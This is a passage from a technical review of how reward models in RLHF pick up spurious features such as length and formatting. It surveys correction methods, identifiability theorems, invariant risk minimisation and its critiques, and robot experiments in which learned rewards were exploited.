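| Model style | Rewards varied with resemblance to particular language models | Classed as resistant, because style is entangled with content |

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues had set the largest acceptable loss at five points, which is generous because about five points separate the top five models on the public leaderboard. In their best-of-N tests, the projection also did better than Huang and colleagues' calibration.

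The amount to remove depends on the model. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence when it could identify the correct answer. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between favouring high confidence and identifying the correct answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which had apparently been using confidence sensibly.

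*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons in a reward model. It covers five features that a program can count: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. CIRM uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each count. It then holds those neurons, fewer than 2 percent of the total, at their median values whenever the model scores a response, as if all responses had the same length and formatting.

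The correction for paragraph bias had modest effects. The RewardBench accuracy of a reward model called FsfairX rose from 86.68 to 86.80 percent. Accuracy fell slightly, from 75.6 to 74.9 percent, on pairs in which the better response had fewer paragraphs, the pairs the correction should help. A policy trained on the corrected model's choices improved its length-controlled win rate from 37.78 to 39.49 percent.

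CIRM uses causal reasoning to block a feature's influence, but someone must first choose the feature. Wang and colleagues' penalty and Kim and colleagues' pairs also require that choice, so none of the three would protect a developer against a feature that nobody had thought to measure.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *SteerRM*. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a few active, often interpretable features. The researchers generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They selected the ten autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, set them to zero and rebuilt the activations from the rest. The method needs such pairs and an autoencoder already trained for the same family of models.

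Sun and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. The correct answer has richer formatting in the Easy pairs, the incorrect answer has richer formatting in the Hard pairs, and the formatting matches in the Normal pairs. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs and 1.0 on Normal pairs. Some loss on Easy pairs is to be expected, because formatting no longer helps the correct answer.

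Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy dropped to between 48 and 60 percent, and they concluded that effective debiasing requires sparse features. But they subtracted the same vector from every response, formatted or not, at several layers. Fein and colleagues' projection changes only the final state and removes only as much of a direction as the response contains, so we can infer little about it from the failure of the cruder method.

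### When a correction removes too much

A reward model that ignored formatting and length would be about equally accurate on the Easy and Hard pairs of RM-Bench. Shinoda and colleagues' results for FsfairX, given here as percentages, show how far the model is from equal accuracy after different corrections.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
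| Local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

Local regression reversed the bias, so the reward model did better when the incorrect answer had the richer style. Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids such trade-offs, but it barely changed the original bias in this reward model. Removing autoencoder features can also overcorrect. Sun and colleagues found features in one reward model and removed them from another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent on Hard pairs but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent on Easy ones.

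Some reward models are already overcorrected. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the newer models that penalised verbosity had learned from data their developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. These models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. A standard length penalty would make them worse, so a developer has to check the direction of a bias before correcting it.

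Overcorrecting for length does the most harm when readers want what the longer answer contains. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) note that people tend to want detail when they ask for an explanation suited to a five-year-old, but a short answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT and classed its comparisons as length-sensitive or length-neutral based on the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. One of the corrections they tested, from Singhal and colleagues, balances the training data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones.

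| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive correction | 63.2% | 30% | 47% |

Balancing and ODIN helped only on length-neutral comparisons and hurt on length-sensitive ones, where the resulting policies were also worse. On length-sensitive prompts, the policy trained with ODIN won 26 percent of comparisons against the policy trained without correction and lost 40 percent. On length-neutral prompts, it won 30 percent and lost 22 percent.

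The adaptive correction is Bu and colleagues' own. It keeps separate scores for quality and length, as ODIN does, but adds a third output that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y).

The resulting policy beat the one from uncorrected training on both kinds of prompt, winning 40 percent to 30 percent on length-sensitive prompts and 34 percent to 26 percent on the others.

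Bu and colleagues' division of the data makes the harm from overcorrection hard to measure exactly. The division depends on which response annotators chose, so some of the length-sensitive "failures" may be cases in which annotators rewarded padding and the correction rightly favored the other response. The adaptive method learns its weights from the same choices, so it may restore the reward for padding along with the reward for detail. The policy comparisons suggest that the corrections did remove something useful, but GPT-4o judged those comparisons and may itself be biased toward longer responses.

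## Why preference data alone cannot show which features are spurious

The corrections for length and flattery start from a feature that someone has already measured. Without that step, even a very large set of comparisons can fail to reveal which features matter, as the following small example shows.

Suppose every answer is either correct or wrong and either long or short, and every training pair sets a long correct answer against a short wrong one. Annotators pick the long correct answer 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.0. Let the reward be

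r = a · correct + b · long,

where "correct" and "long" equal 1 if the answer has that property and 0 if it does not. The gap in every training pair is a + b, so any two weights that add up to 1.0 fit the data equally well.

| Reward | Long correct | Short correct | Long wrong | Short wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Length only (a = 0, b = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
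| Half and half (a = b = 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three rewards have the same training loss and the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. They differ only on comparisons that no annotator judged, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. If a policy writes long wrong answers, the length-only reward scores them as highly as correct answers of the same length.

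Training still has to produce one pair of weights, and which pair it produces depends on the model rather than the annotators. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, would favour the half-and-half reward here. If the model represented length on a scale three times as large, the same penalty would favour a reward that draws 0.9 of the gap from length and 0.1 from accuracy.

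In general terms, the argument has four steps:

1. Preference training uses only the differences in score within the recorded pairs.
2. Two rewards with the same differences on those pairs fit the data equally well, however many pairs there are.
3. If two features always go together in the pairs, a reward based on one can have the same differences as a reward based on the other.
4. Optimisation can lead the policy to write responses in which the features come apart, and the two rewards rank those responses differently.

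### When the features sometimes disagree

Real features rarely go together without exception. Even in the legal comparisons described earlier, the better output was the shorter one about eleven times.

Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 pairs compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and that annotators choose the correct answer in 12 of them. The gap in these pairs is a − b. A 60 percent share corresponds to a gap of 0.4, which together with a + b = 1.0 gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. But with only 20 pairs, the true share could easily be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, so b, the weight on length, could be between about −0.1 and 0.7. A million pairs with the same proportion of exceptions would narrow that range to between 0.25 and 0.34.

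More data of the same kind can therefore show how strongly length predicts the annotators' choices once correctness is fixed, but not why. The 0.3 weight on length might come from taste, from useful detail that "correct" does not capture, or from a confounder. If every long answer in the data is also confident in tone, the weight may reflect confidence instead. Separating the two requires answers that are long but not confident, or confident but not long, and nobody will think to look for them without already suspecting confidence.

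### What infinite data would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what comparisons reveal about a reward. Their setting is sequential. An agent moves through a series of states, each step earns a reward, and the return G is the discounted total. Annotators compare whole trajectories and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a parameter β for how reliably they pick the better one. If p is the probability that they prefer trajectory 2 to trajectory 1, then

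G₂ − G₁ = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)).

Infinitely many comparisons reveal p for every pair. Comparing each trajectory with one fixed reference then gives every return, up to a shared constant. The theorem is that such comparisons determine the reward function except for two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate and Φ is any function of the state that has the same value in all starting states. These additions cancel along a trajectory and leave only a constant. The second is any change to the reward for steps the agent can never reach. If annotators never made mistakes, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the returns, and the scale of the reward would be unknown too.

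The first kind of change is harmless. For a chat assistant, the equivalent is adding a constant to the scores of all responses to the same prompt, which changes neither best-of-N nor the KL-regularised optimum. So if annotators compared every possible pair of responses often enough, and chose as the formula assumes, the data would determine everything about the reward behind their choices that affects the policy.

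Skalse and colleagues note that if a reward learned in one environment guides an agent in another with very different reachable states, there are no guarantees, and the result depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. In the example above, the unreachable states are long wrong answers, which the data leave out. They also prove that a learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the probabilities of moving between states change, but that theorem covers learning from demonstrations, not from comparisons of this kind.

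Even data with full coverage does not show which features are causes. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a yes-or-no label, two yes-or-no features and data pooled from two equally large environments. Two different causal models produce the same pooled data.

| | If A causes the label | If B causes the label |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
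| B matches the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |

In the pooled data, A matches the label 75 percent of the time and B 85 percent under either model. The features disagree in 32.5 percent of cases, but each combination of features and label has the same frequency under both models, so no amount of pooled data can show which feature will keep its relation to the label in a new environment.

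Lin and colleagues prove that the example is typical. Whenever the spurious features are related to the label in the pooled distribution, another causal model produces the same distribution with a different set of stable features, including at least one that was spurious in the original model. The proof uses the fact that the variables in a joint distribution can be drawn in any order. The new model draws the spurious feature first, then the label given that feature, and then the original stable feature given both. The joint distribution is unchanged, but the spurious feature now acts as the cause of the label.

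They also tested this on images of handwritten digits in two colours. The digit's shape determined the label in one dataset, and its colour determined the label in the other. In each dataset, the feature that did not determine the label was still related to it, and that relation reversed in the test images. Ordinary training scored 14.5 percent when shape was the cause and 80.1 percent when colour was. EIIL, a method that guesses the environments from the training data, scored 67.2 and 17.8 percent. A method given the true environments did well on both, with 66.4 and 84.7 percent.

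In both of Lin and colleagues' models, the label influences one of the features. This cannot happen directly in preference data, because annotators choose after the text is written. But the label may reflect something earlier that can affect the text, such as how good an answer the writer had in mind. The same comparisons could arise whether quality causes length, because writers say more when they have a good answer, or length causes quality, because extra detail makes answers good.

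Without further assumptions, we also cannot split text into its underlying factors before looking at any labels and then decide which factors should count. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though almost everywhere each component of f(z) changes with every original factor.

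The proof converts each factor to a standard normal variable, rotates the result so that every new axis mixes all the old ones, and then reverses the conversion. Rotation does not change the distribution of independent standard normal variables. If accuracy and length were two such variables, (accuracy + length)/√2 and (accuracy − length)/√2 would be too, and a model built on these mixtures could generate exactly the same texts. In a linear model, preference labels help a little by showing the one direction in which the reward rises, but they do not show how much of that direction is quality and how much is bias.

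The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also leaves open whether a well-chosen method could exploit some structure in real data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets, and found that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they saw no way to tell which models had separated the factors well.

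### Learned rewards in robot tasks

Researchers saw the practical consequences in control tasks before they studied them closely in language models. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem for rewards learned from comparisons.

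The researchers used three simulated tasks with known true rewards, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. They generated trajectories of varying skill by adding random actions to an expert policy, labelled 52,326 pairs according to the true reward, and trained a small neural network on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

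| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so weak optimisation was not to blame. In the reaching task, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4. The arm trained on the learned reward folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds on average, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed, and the policy raised joint speeds far beyond any in the data.

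The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance from spoon to mouth and its absolute value rise and fall together, and the learned reward depended on the signed distance. Spoon position matters for feeding, so a list of irrelevant features would not have included it. Tien and colleagues found that deleting the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding.

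The labels in these experiments were free of human bias, so the gaps in the data were enough to cause the failures. Adding noise to the labels made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy with two of the four kinds of noise was at least as high as with perfect labels. Hiding a causal feature from the reward model did even more damage. When the model had no information about the food, feeding success fell from 97 to 4 percent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information missing still succeeded 99 percent of the time.

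Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution, but performance got worse because the policy exploited the penalty as well. Their penalty relied on a learned classifier, so the result does not carry over directly to the KL term in RLHF. Their success rates are also weak evidence about language models, because their networks were tiny and trained from scratch, whereas a reward model built on a language model already knows a great deal about text. That knowledge may help it learn better features, but then the knowledge, rather than the preference comparisons, would be distinguishing those features from spurious ones.

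### What can break the tie

Separating accuracy from length requires information from outside the comparisons, and each possible source of that information works only under an assumption that the comparisons cannot confirm.

| Extra information | How it helps | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | A length bonus that fits one part of the data fits another part badly | The causes of quality are the same everywhere, and every spurious correlation changes somewhere |
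| Interventions | Someone changes the length of an answer and checks whether the choice changes | The edit changes nothing else that matters |
| Stated reasons | Annotators say that they chose an answer because it was correct | People know why they chose and report it accurately |
| Differences between annotators | Features that only some annotators reward are suspect | No spurious feature appeals to all of them |
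| A prior about quality | Someone decides in advance that length should not count | The decision is right and covers the features in use |

Lin and colleagues' method learns environments from side information, such as the time or place of each example. They show that the method works if and only if the side information meets two conditions. First, it must add nothing to the prediction of the label once the stable features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, it must provide a way to divide the data that changes the feature's relation to the label. If the method can fit the division freely to the examples and labels themselves, the first condition fails, so a developer cannot in general create environments from the preference data alone.

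In one test, a model had to recognise smiles in photographs in which smiling correlated with gender. With one extra attribute as side information, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6 percent, the same as with ordinary training. With seven attributes, such as age and eyeglasses, it rose to 67.3 percent. A method that was given gender itself reached 75.0 percent.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, use differences between annotators in a similar way. They assume that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some hidden features of the text. If the annotators' weights vary enough, the data determine the group of features that all annotators use. That group contains exactly the quality features if every annotator responds to every quality feature and no spurious feature influences all annotators. The theorem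 needs no list of spurious features, but the experiments cover only the case where the spurious feature is known.

Ng and colleagues point out that nobody could distinguish a spurious feature that every annotator rewards from a real cause of quality. The best-known biases may be of this kind. If annotators in every environment like long answers, the length bonus is stable and an invariance method would not remove it. Annotators' stated reasons might help if they noticed their own liking for length, but otherwise the developer still needs a standard of quality from outside the labels.

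### Statistical tools for hidden confounders

Statisticians have methods for estimating causal effects when a confounder is unmeasured. These methods could in principle correct for users' unrecorded expertise, which shapes both their questions and their preferences. They could not correct for an annotator's taste for length, because that taste is a real cause of the label. None of these methods is standard in reward modelling.

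An instrumental variable changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome in no other way. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using one against reward hacking, to estimate how response quality affects preference without the influence of surface features. A suitable instrument is hard to find. A developer could randomly assign prompts to a stronger or a weaker language model, which would change the quality of the answers. But it would also change their length, their tone and anything else that differs between the models, and those changes can affect the label too. To trust the instrument, the developer would have to know that it does not change any spurious feature, including the unlisted ones.

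Proxy methods use measurements that contain information about the confounder. If the confounder is a user's expertise, these might be the vocabulary of their earlier messages and their stated occupation. The usual approach needs two proxies, one that does not directly affect the choice and another that the responses do not affect. *ProximalFM* (Gamella, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimation as hard even with both proxies, because it involves an unstable equation that takes a lot of data to solve and is sensitive to settings. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) proves that an agent's past and present observations can act as proxies for a hidden state, which makes the expected reward recoverable. That result requires a sequence of observations over time, which a single comparison between two texts does not provide.

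The deconfounder, which Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in 2019, may suit text better in one respect, because it needs many possible causes but no proxies. It fits a model of how the causes vary together, infers a hidden variable that would explain the pattern, and adjusts for it as if it had been measured. It assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one of the causes, because the pattern would not reveal such a confounder. Alexander D'Amour soon gave counterexamples in which different causal effects fit the same data even with many causes. He also pointed out that if the causes determine the hidden variable exactly, overlap fails, meaning that some combinations of causes cannot occur once the variable is fixed. With text, the causes would be features of the response, so someone would have to choose which features to measure before using the method.

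## Training methods that separate out spurious features without naming them

A developer with no list of spurious features needs other evidence that a feature does not belong in the reward. Some methods divide the data into environments and treat a feature as suspect if its relation to the label changes between environments. Others compress or split the reward model's internal representation to try to move unlisted spurious features into a part that does not affect the score.

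### Looking for what holds in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea of environments with photographs of cows and camels. A classifier trained mostly on cows in pastures learns to rely on green backgrounds and misclassifies a cow at the beach. But if cows stand on grass in 80 percent of the pictures from one country and 90 percent from another, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable sign of a cow.

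Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation Φ of the input on which a single classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(· ∘ Φ) in every environment e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, turns the condition into a penalty. The preference loss is a classification loss on the difference between two scores, so the method carries over to a reward model r:

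Σ_e [ L_e(r) + λ · (dL_e(w·r)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where L_e is the preference loss in environment e. The derivative is zero when scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not improve the fit in that environment.

Suppose two companies supply equal numbers of comparisons. Between answers of equal quality, the longer one wins 80 percent of the time in the first company's data and 60 percent in the second's. Ordinary training fits the pooled figure of 70 percent with a length bonus of 0.85, but the first company's data alone would give 1.39 and the second's 0.41, so both derivatives are nonzero and the length bonus incurs a penalty. Correct answers beat wrong ones 73 percent of the time in both datasets, so a reward gap of 1.0 for correctness fits both and incurs no penalty. If the penalty's weight λ is large enough, the reward model drops length and keeps correctness without anyone having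 to mention length.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digit's shape matched the label 75 percent of the time in both the training and test images. Colour matched it 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 17.1 percent with ordinary training and 66.9 percent with IRM, close to the 73.0 percent of a model trained on grey images. IRM's input did not identify colour as the spurious feature, but the researchers knew it was and built the environments by varying how often colour matched the label.

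Such a method may find fewer spurious features in preference data. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that when the task is to predict human annotations, the relation between input and label is often the same in every environment, which favours ordinary training. Preference labels are annotations, so the method would not penalise a reward model for learning a taste that all annotators share.

### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

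The need for many training environments is a serious obstacle for invariant risk minimization (IRM). Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features keep a fixed relation to the label and d_e others change between environments. With unlimited data and linear functions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, some predictor that relies on the changing features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

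If lists predict the label strongly in environment A and weakly in B, and flattery does the reverse, some mixture of the two predicts the label equally well in both and so looks invariant. A third environment would expose this mixture, but with a third spurious feature, another mixture would look invariant across all three. Two environments were enough for the coloured digits, where colour was the only spurious feature. A reward that depends on fifty independent spurious features would need at least fifty-one environments, and a developer who cannot list the features does not know how many there are.

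For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the changing features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. It nearly satisfies the IRM penalty because almost no training examples fall in the region where it uses those features. In a sufficiently different environment it acts like an ordinary model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the spurious correlations reverse there. The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. The result is still worrying for reward models, since optimisation tends to push a policy's responses away from the training data.

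The practical version of IRM can also fail when the exact version would succeed. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour. In one of their examples, shape matches the label 90 percent of the time. Colour matches it 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 75 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test. They calculated each solution's squared loss with unlimited data.

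| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form of IRM, on which IRMv1 is based, relied on colour even more than ordinary training did. Kamath and colleagues prove that this failure can persist even with infinitely many environments. They also mention Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM can beat ordinary training, but only when the environments overlap substantially. Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear example depends on environments that barely overlap.

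Two of IRM's four inventors later published one of the experiments most damaging to these methods. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They used the same networks and the same search for settings for each method, and trained 45,900 networks in all. They concluded that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the state of the art. On the PACS dataset, it averaged 85.7 percent accuracy on unseen environments, against 84.5 percent for the best published method. Part of that margin may come from their larger networks, but that would not affect the comparison among the nine methods.

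In six of the seven datasets, however, the environments differ in what the images look like and probably not in how images relate to labels. Only the coloured digits clearly have a correlation that reverses, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a method removes spurious features. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that the benchmark may also understate how well such methods work, because researchers choose settings using validation data with the same spurious correlation as the training data, which favours models that use it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had anticipated this problem, and they regard a method as incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. A developer who does not know the spurious features has no validation set free of them for choosing settings.

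IRM has not always worked on the coloured digits either. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports running Arjovsky and colleagues' code on another version of the digits, with the environments defined in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either definition, while a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

### Guessing the environments

Preference datasets rarely come with labelled environments. The annotator, the date and the language model that wrote each response could serve as substitutes if they were recorded. Otherwise, a developer can try to construct environments from an ordinary model's mistakes.

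Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed one way of doing this, environment inference, in 2021. It trains a reference model f, keeps it fixed, and gives each example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e. The probabilities are the ones that make the IRM penalty as large as possible:

maximise over q: Σ_e [ d/dw (1/N) Σ_i q_i(e) · ℓ(w·f(x_i), y_i) at w = 1 ]²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example. If the reference model relies on colour, the best split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. IRM then trains a new model on these environments and finds that colour is unstable.

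Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in the same year, needs no environments. It trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the set M of examples that the model gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight α on them:

Σ_{i not in M} ℓ_i + α · Σ_{i in M} ℓ_i.

In the pooled training data for the coloured digits, colour matches the label 85 percent of the time and shape 75 percent. A first model that follows colour gets the other 15 percent wrong. With α = 5, colour matches the label in only 53 percent of the reweighted data, while shape still matches in 75 percent, so the second model should rely on shape. With α = 20, colour matches in only 22 percent, so predicting the opposite of the label that colour indicates would be right 78 percent of the time, more often than following shape. The right value of α depends on the strength of the spurious correlation, and Liu and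 colleagues tuned the method on validation data with labelled groups.

Both methods assume that the ordinary model relies mainly on the spurious feature. In Kamath and colleagues' example, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the ordinary model would rely on shape and misclassify the images with misleading shapes. Giving those images nine times the weight would make shape useless and leave colour as the only signal. The same assumption is why environment inference did so badly in Lin and colleagues' experiment when colour determined the label.

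Noisy labels are another difficulty with preference data. When annotators pick the better answer 73 percent of the time, even a perfect reward model disagrees with 27 percent of their choices. Just Train Twice would give those choices extra weight and train the second model to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

Invariance has had some use in reward learning. Ovinnikov and colleagues (2024) applied it to rewards learned from demonstrations, where an algorithm infers experts' goals from their behavior. When demonstrations come from different sources, the learned reward can favor habits peculiar to some of them. They penalized rewards that fit the sources differently, and policies trained on the resulting rewards did better when the dynamics of the simulated task changed. Instead of requiring a list of spurious features, the method assumes that the experts share a goal but not their incidental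 habits. Ng and colleagues make the same assumption about annotators.

### Recovering the quality features with a guarantee

Ng and colleagues aim to separate the hidden features behind a text into a spurious group and a bias-free group, and to train the reward model on the bias-free group alone. Their theorem for unknown spurious features, described earlier, requires annotators to disagree a great deal. If the text has n hidden features, the annotators must have among them n reward functions whose weights on those features are linearly independent. The theorem also assumes noisy numerical rewards, whereas preference data record only choices.

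A companion theorem covers the case where the developer can measure a stand-in S for the spurious feature, such as length or the presence of a phrase. The bias-free features are defined as the largest group that is independent of S. The main assumption is that S influences the text richly enough that any event that depends on the spurious features becomes more or less likely for at least some change in S. Under this assumption, a learned representation that is independent of S cannot contain spurious information, because some event defined by that representation would then change in probability with S.

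The theorem guarantees recovery of the true features only up to an invertible transformation, so the learned numbers may be a scrambled version of those features but contain the same information. This is enough for training a reward, and it is easier than recovering each feature separately, which Locatello and colleagues had proved impossible without further assumptions. But the definition of bias-free is so strict that it would exclude quality in the legal comparisons, where better work was longer.

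Ng and colleagues' method, CARD, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few numbers and reconstructs the text from them. Write T for the prompt and response and Z for the numbers, of which Z_C is the supposedly bias-free part. The loss is

−E[log p(T | Z)] + β · KL(q(Z | T) ‖ p(Z | S)) + λ · HSIC(Z_C, S).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second keeps the numbers close to a distribution that may depend on S, and the third penalises statistical dependence between Z_C and S. A small reward model then learns from Z_C with the usual preference loss.

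One experiment planted "Yes, you are right" mostly in preferred answers and varied how often it accompanied the correct answer in the test data. Another used shoe reviews in which positive examples mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each method's accuracy on the test set where it did worst.

| Method | Planted agreement | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
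| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

These are large improvements, but they start from a low base and come from small, old language models, BERT and GPT-2. The separation was also incomplete. In the shoe reviews, a reward model trained only on the supposedly spurious numbers still reached 53 percent on its worst test set. CARD also received the planted feature as S in both experiments.

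### Compressing the representation and splitting it

InfoRM, a method that Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no causal model and needs no stand-in for the spurious feature. It limits how much information can reach the score. The reward model turns its internal state h into a random vector z and computes the score from z, with the loss

−log σ(r(z_chosen) − r(z_rejected)) + β · Σ KL(q(z | h) ‖ N(0, I)),

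where the sum covers the two responses and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The second term makes information costly, so training should keep only what helps to predict the label.

Instead of using a list of spurious features, a bottleneck relies on the assumption that such features contribute little to predicting people's choices. That is surely true of some, but a feature like length predicts choices well and takes only one number to represent, so a bottleneck is likely to keep it. It may also drop a rare sign of quality if representing that sign adds more to the bottleneck's penalty than it removes from the prediction error.

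Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by splitting the vector in two. Their method, CausalRM, computes the reward from a "causal" part z_c of 128 numbers and sends everything else to a "non-causal" part z_n of 512. Its loss is

L_pref(z_c) + λ₁ · KL(z_c) + λ₂ · KL(z_n) + λ₃ · L_rec − λ₄ · L_adv.

L_pref is the preference loss, and the two KL terms limit the information in each part. L_rec, the error in reconstructing h from both parts together, discourages the model from discarding information. L_adv is the loss of a second predictor, the adversary, which predicts the annotator's choice from z_n. The adversary is trained to minimize L_adv and the rest of the model to maximize it, so z_n should end up containing nothing that predicts the choice.

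Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred and 20 percent of rejected answers in a dialogue dataset. In the test data, they added it to 30 percent of each. They gave CausalRM no information about the phrase. In a separate experiment, they trained policies to solve mathematics problems, starting from a model with an accuracy of 66.9 percent.

| Reward model | Accuracy with planted phrase | Change from clean training data | Accuracy of mathematics policy |
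|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 points | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 points | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points | 74.0% |

CausalRM did best on both. On the planted phrase, it also beat ODIN (66.7 percent) and Wang and colleagues' penalty (67.1 percent), which had the feature to remove specified in advance. In mathematics, GoalRM, a contrastive method with no causal structure, achieved most of the same gain. In dialogue, with a Qwen model as judge, the policy trained with CausalRM won 54.8 percent of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 12.1 percent.

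CausalRM's rewards also varied less with length. When Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematics answers by length, the groups' average rewards had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty. Such averages can hide an effect that differs between prompts, as Fawkes and Evans' example showed. A more direct experiment tested sensitivity to content by changing only the final answer from right to wrong. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1 percent of cases, the ordinary reward model in 65.0 percent and InfoRM in 29.1 percent.

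The causal argument does not easily explain these results. When only one of two training answers contained the planted phrase, that answer was preferred 94 percent of the time, so the phrase strongly predicted the choice. The adversarial term removes predictors of the choice from z_n, and the preference loss draws them into z_c. The loss does not distinguish spurious predictors from real ones. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered, but the proof assumes several environments and a representation that is the same in all of them. They used no environments in training, so the theorem does not apply to the method as they ran it.

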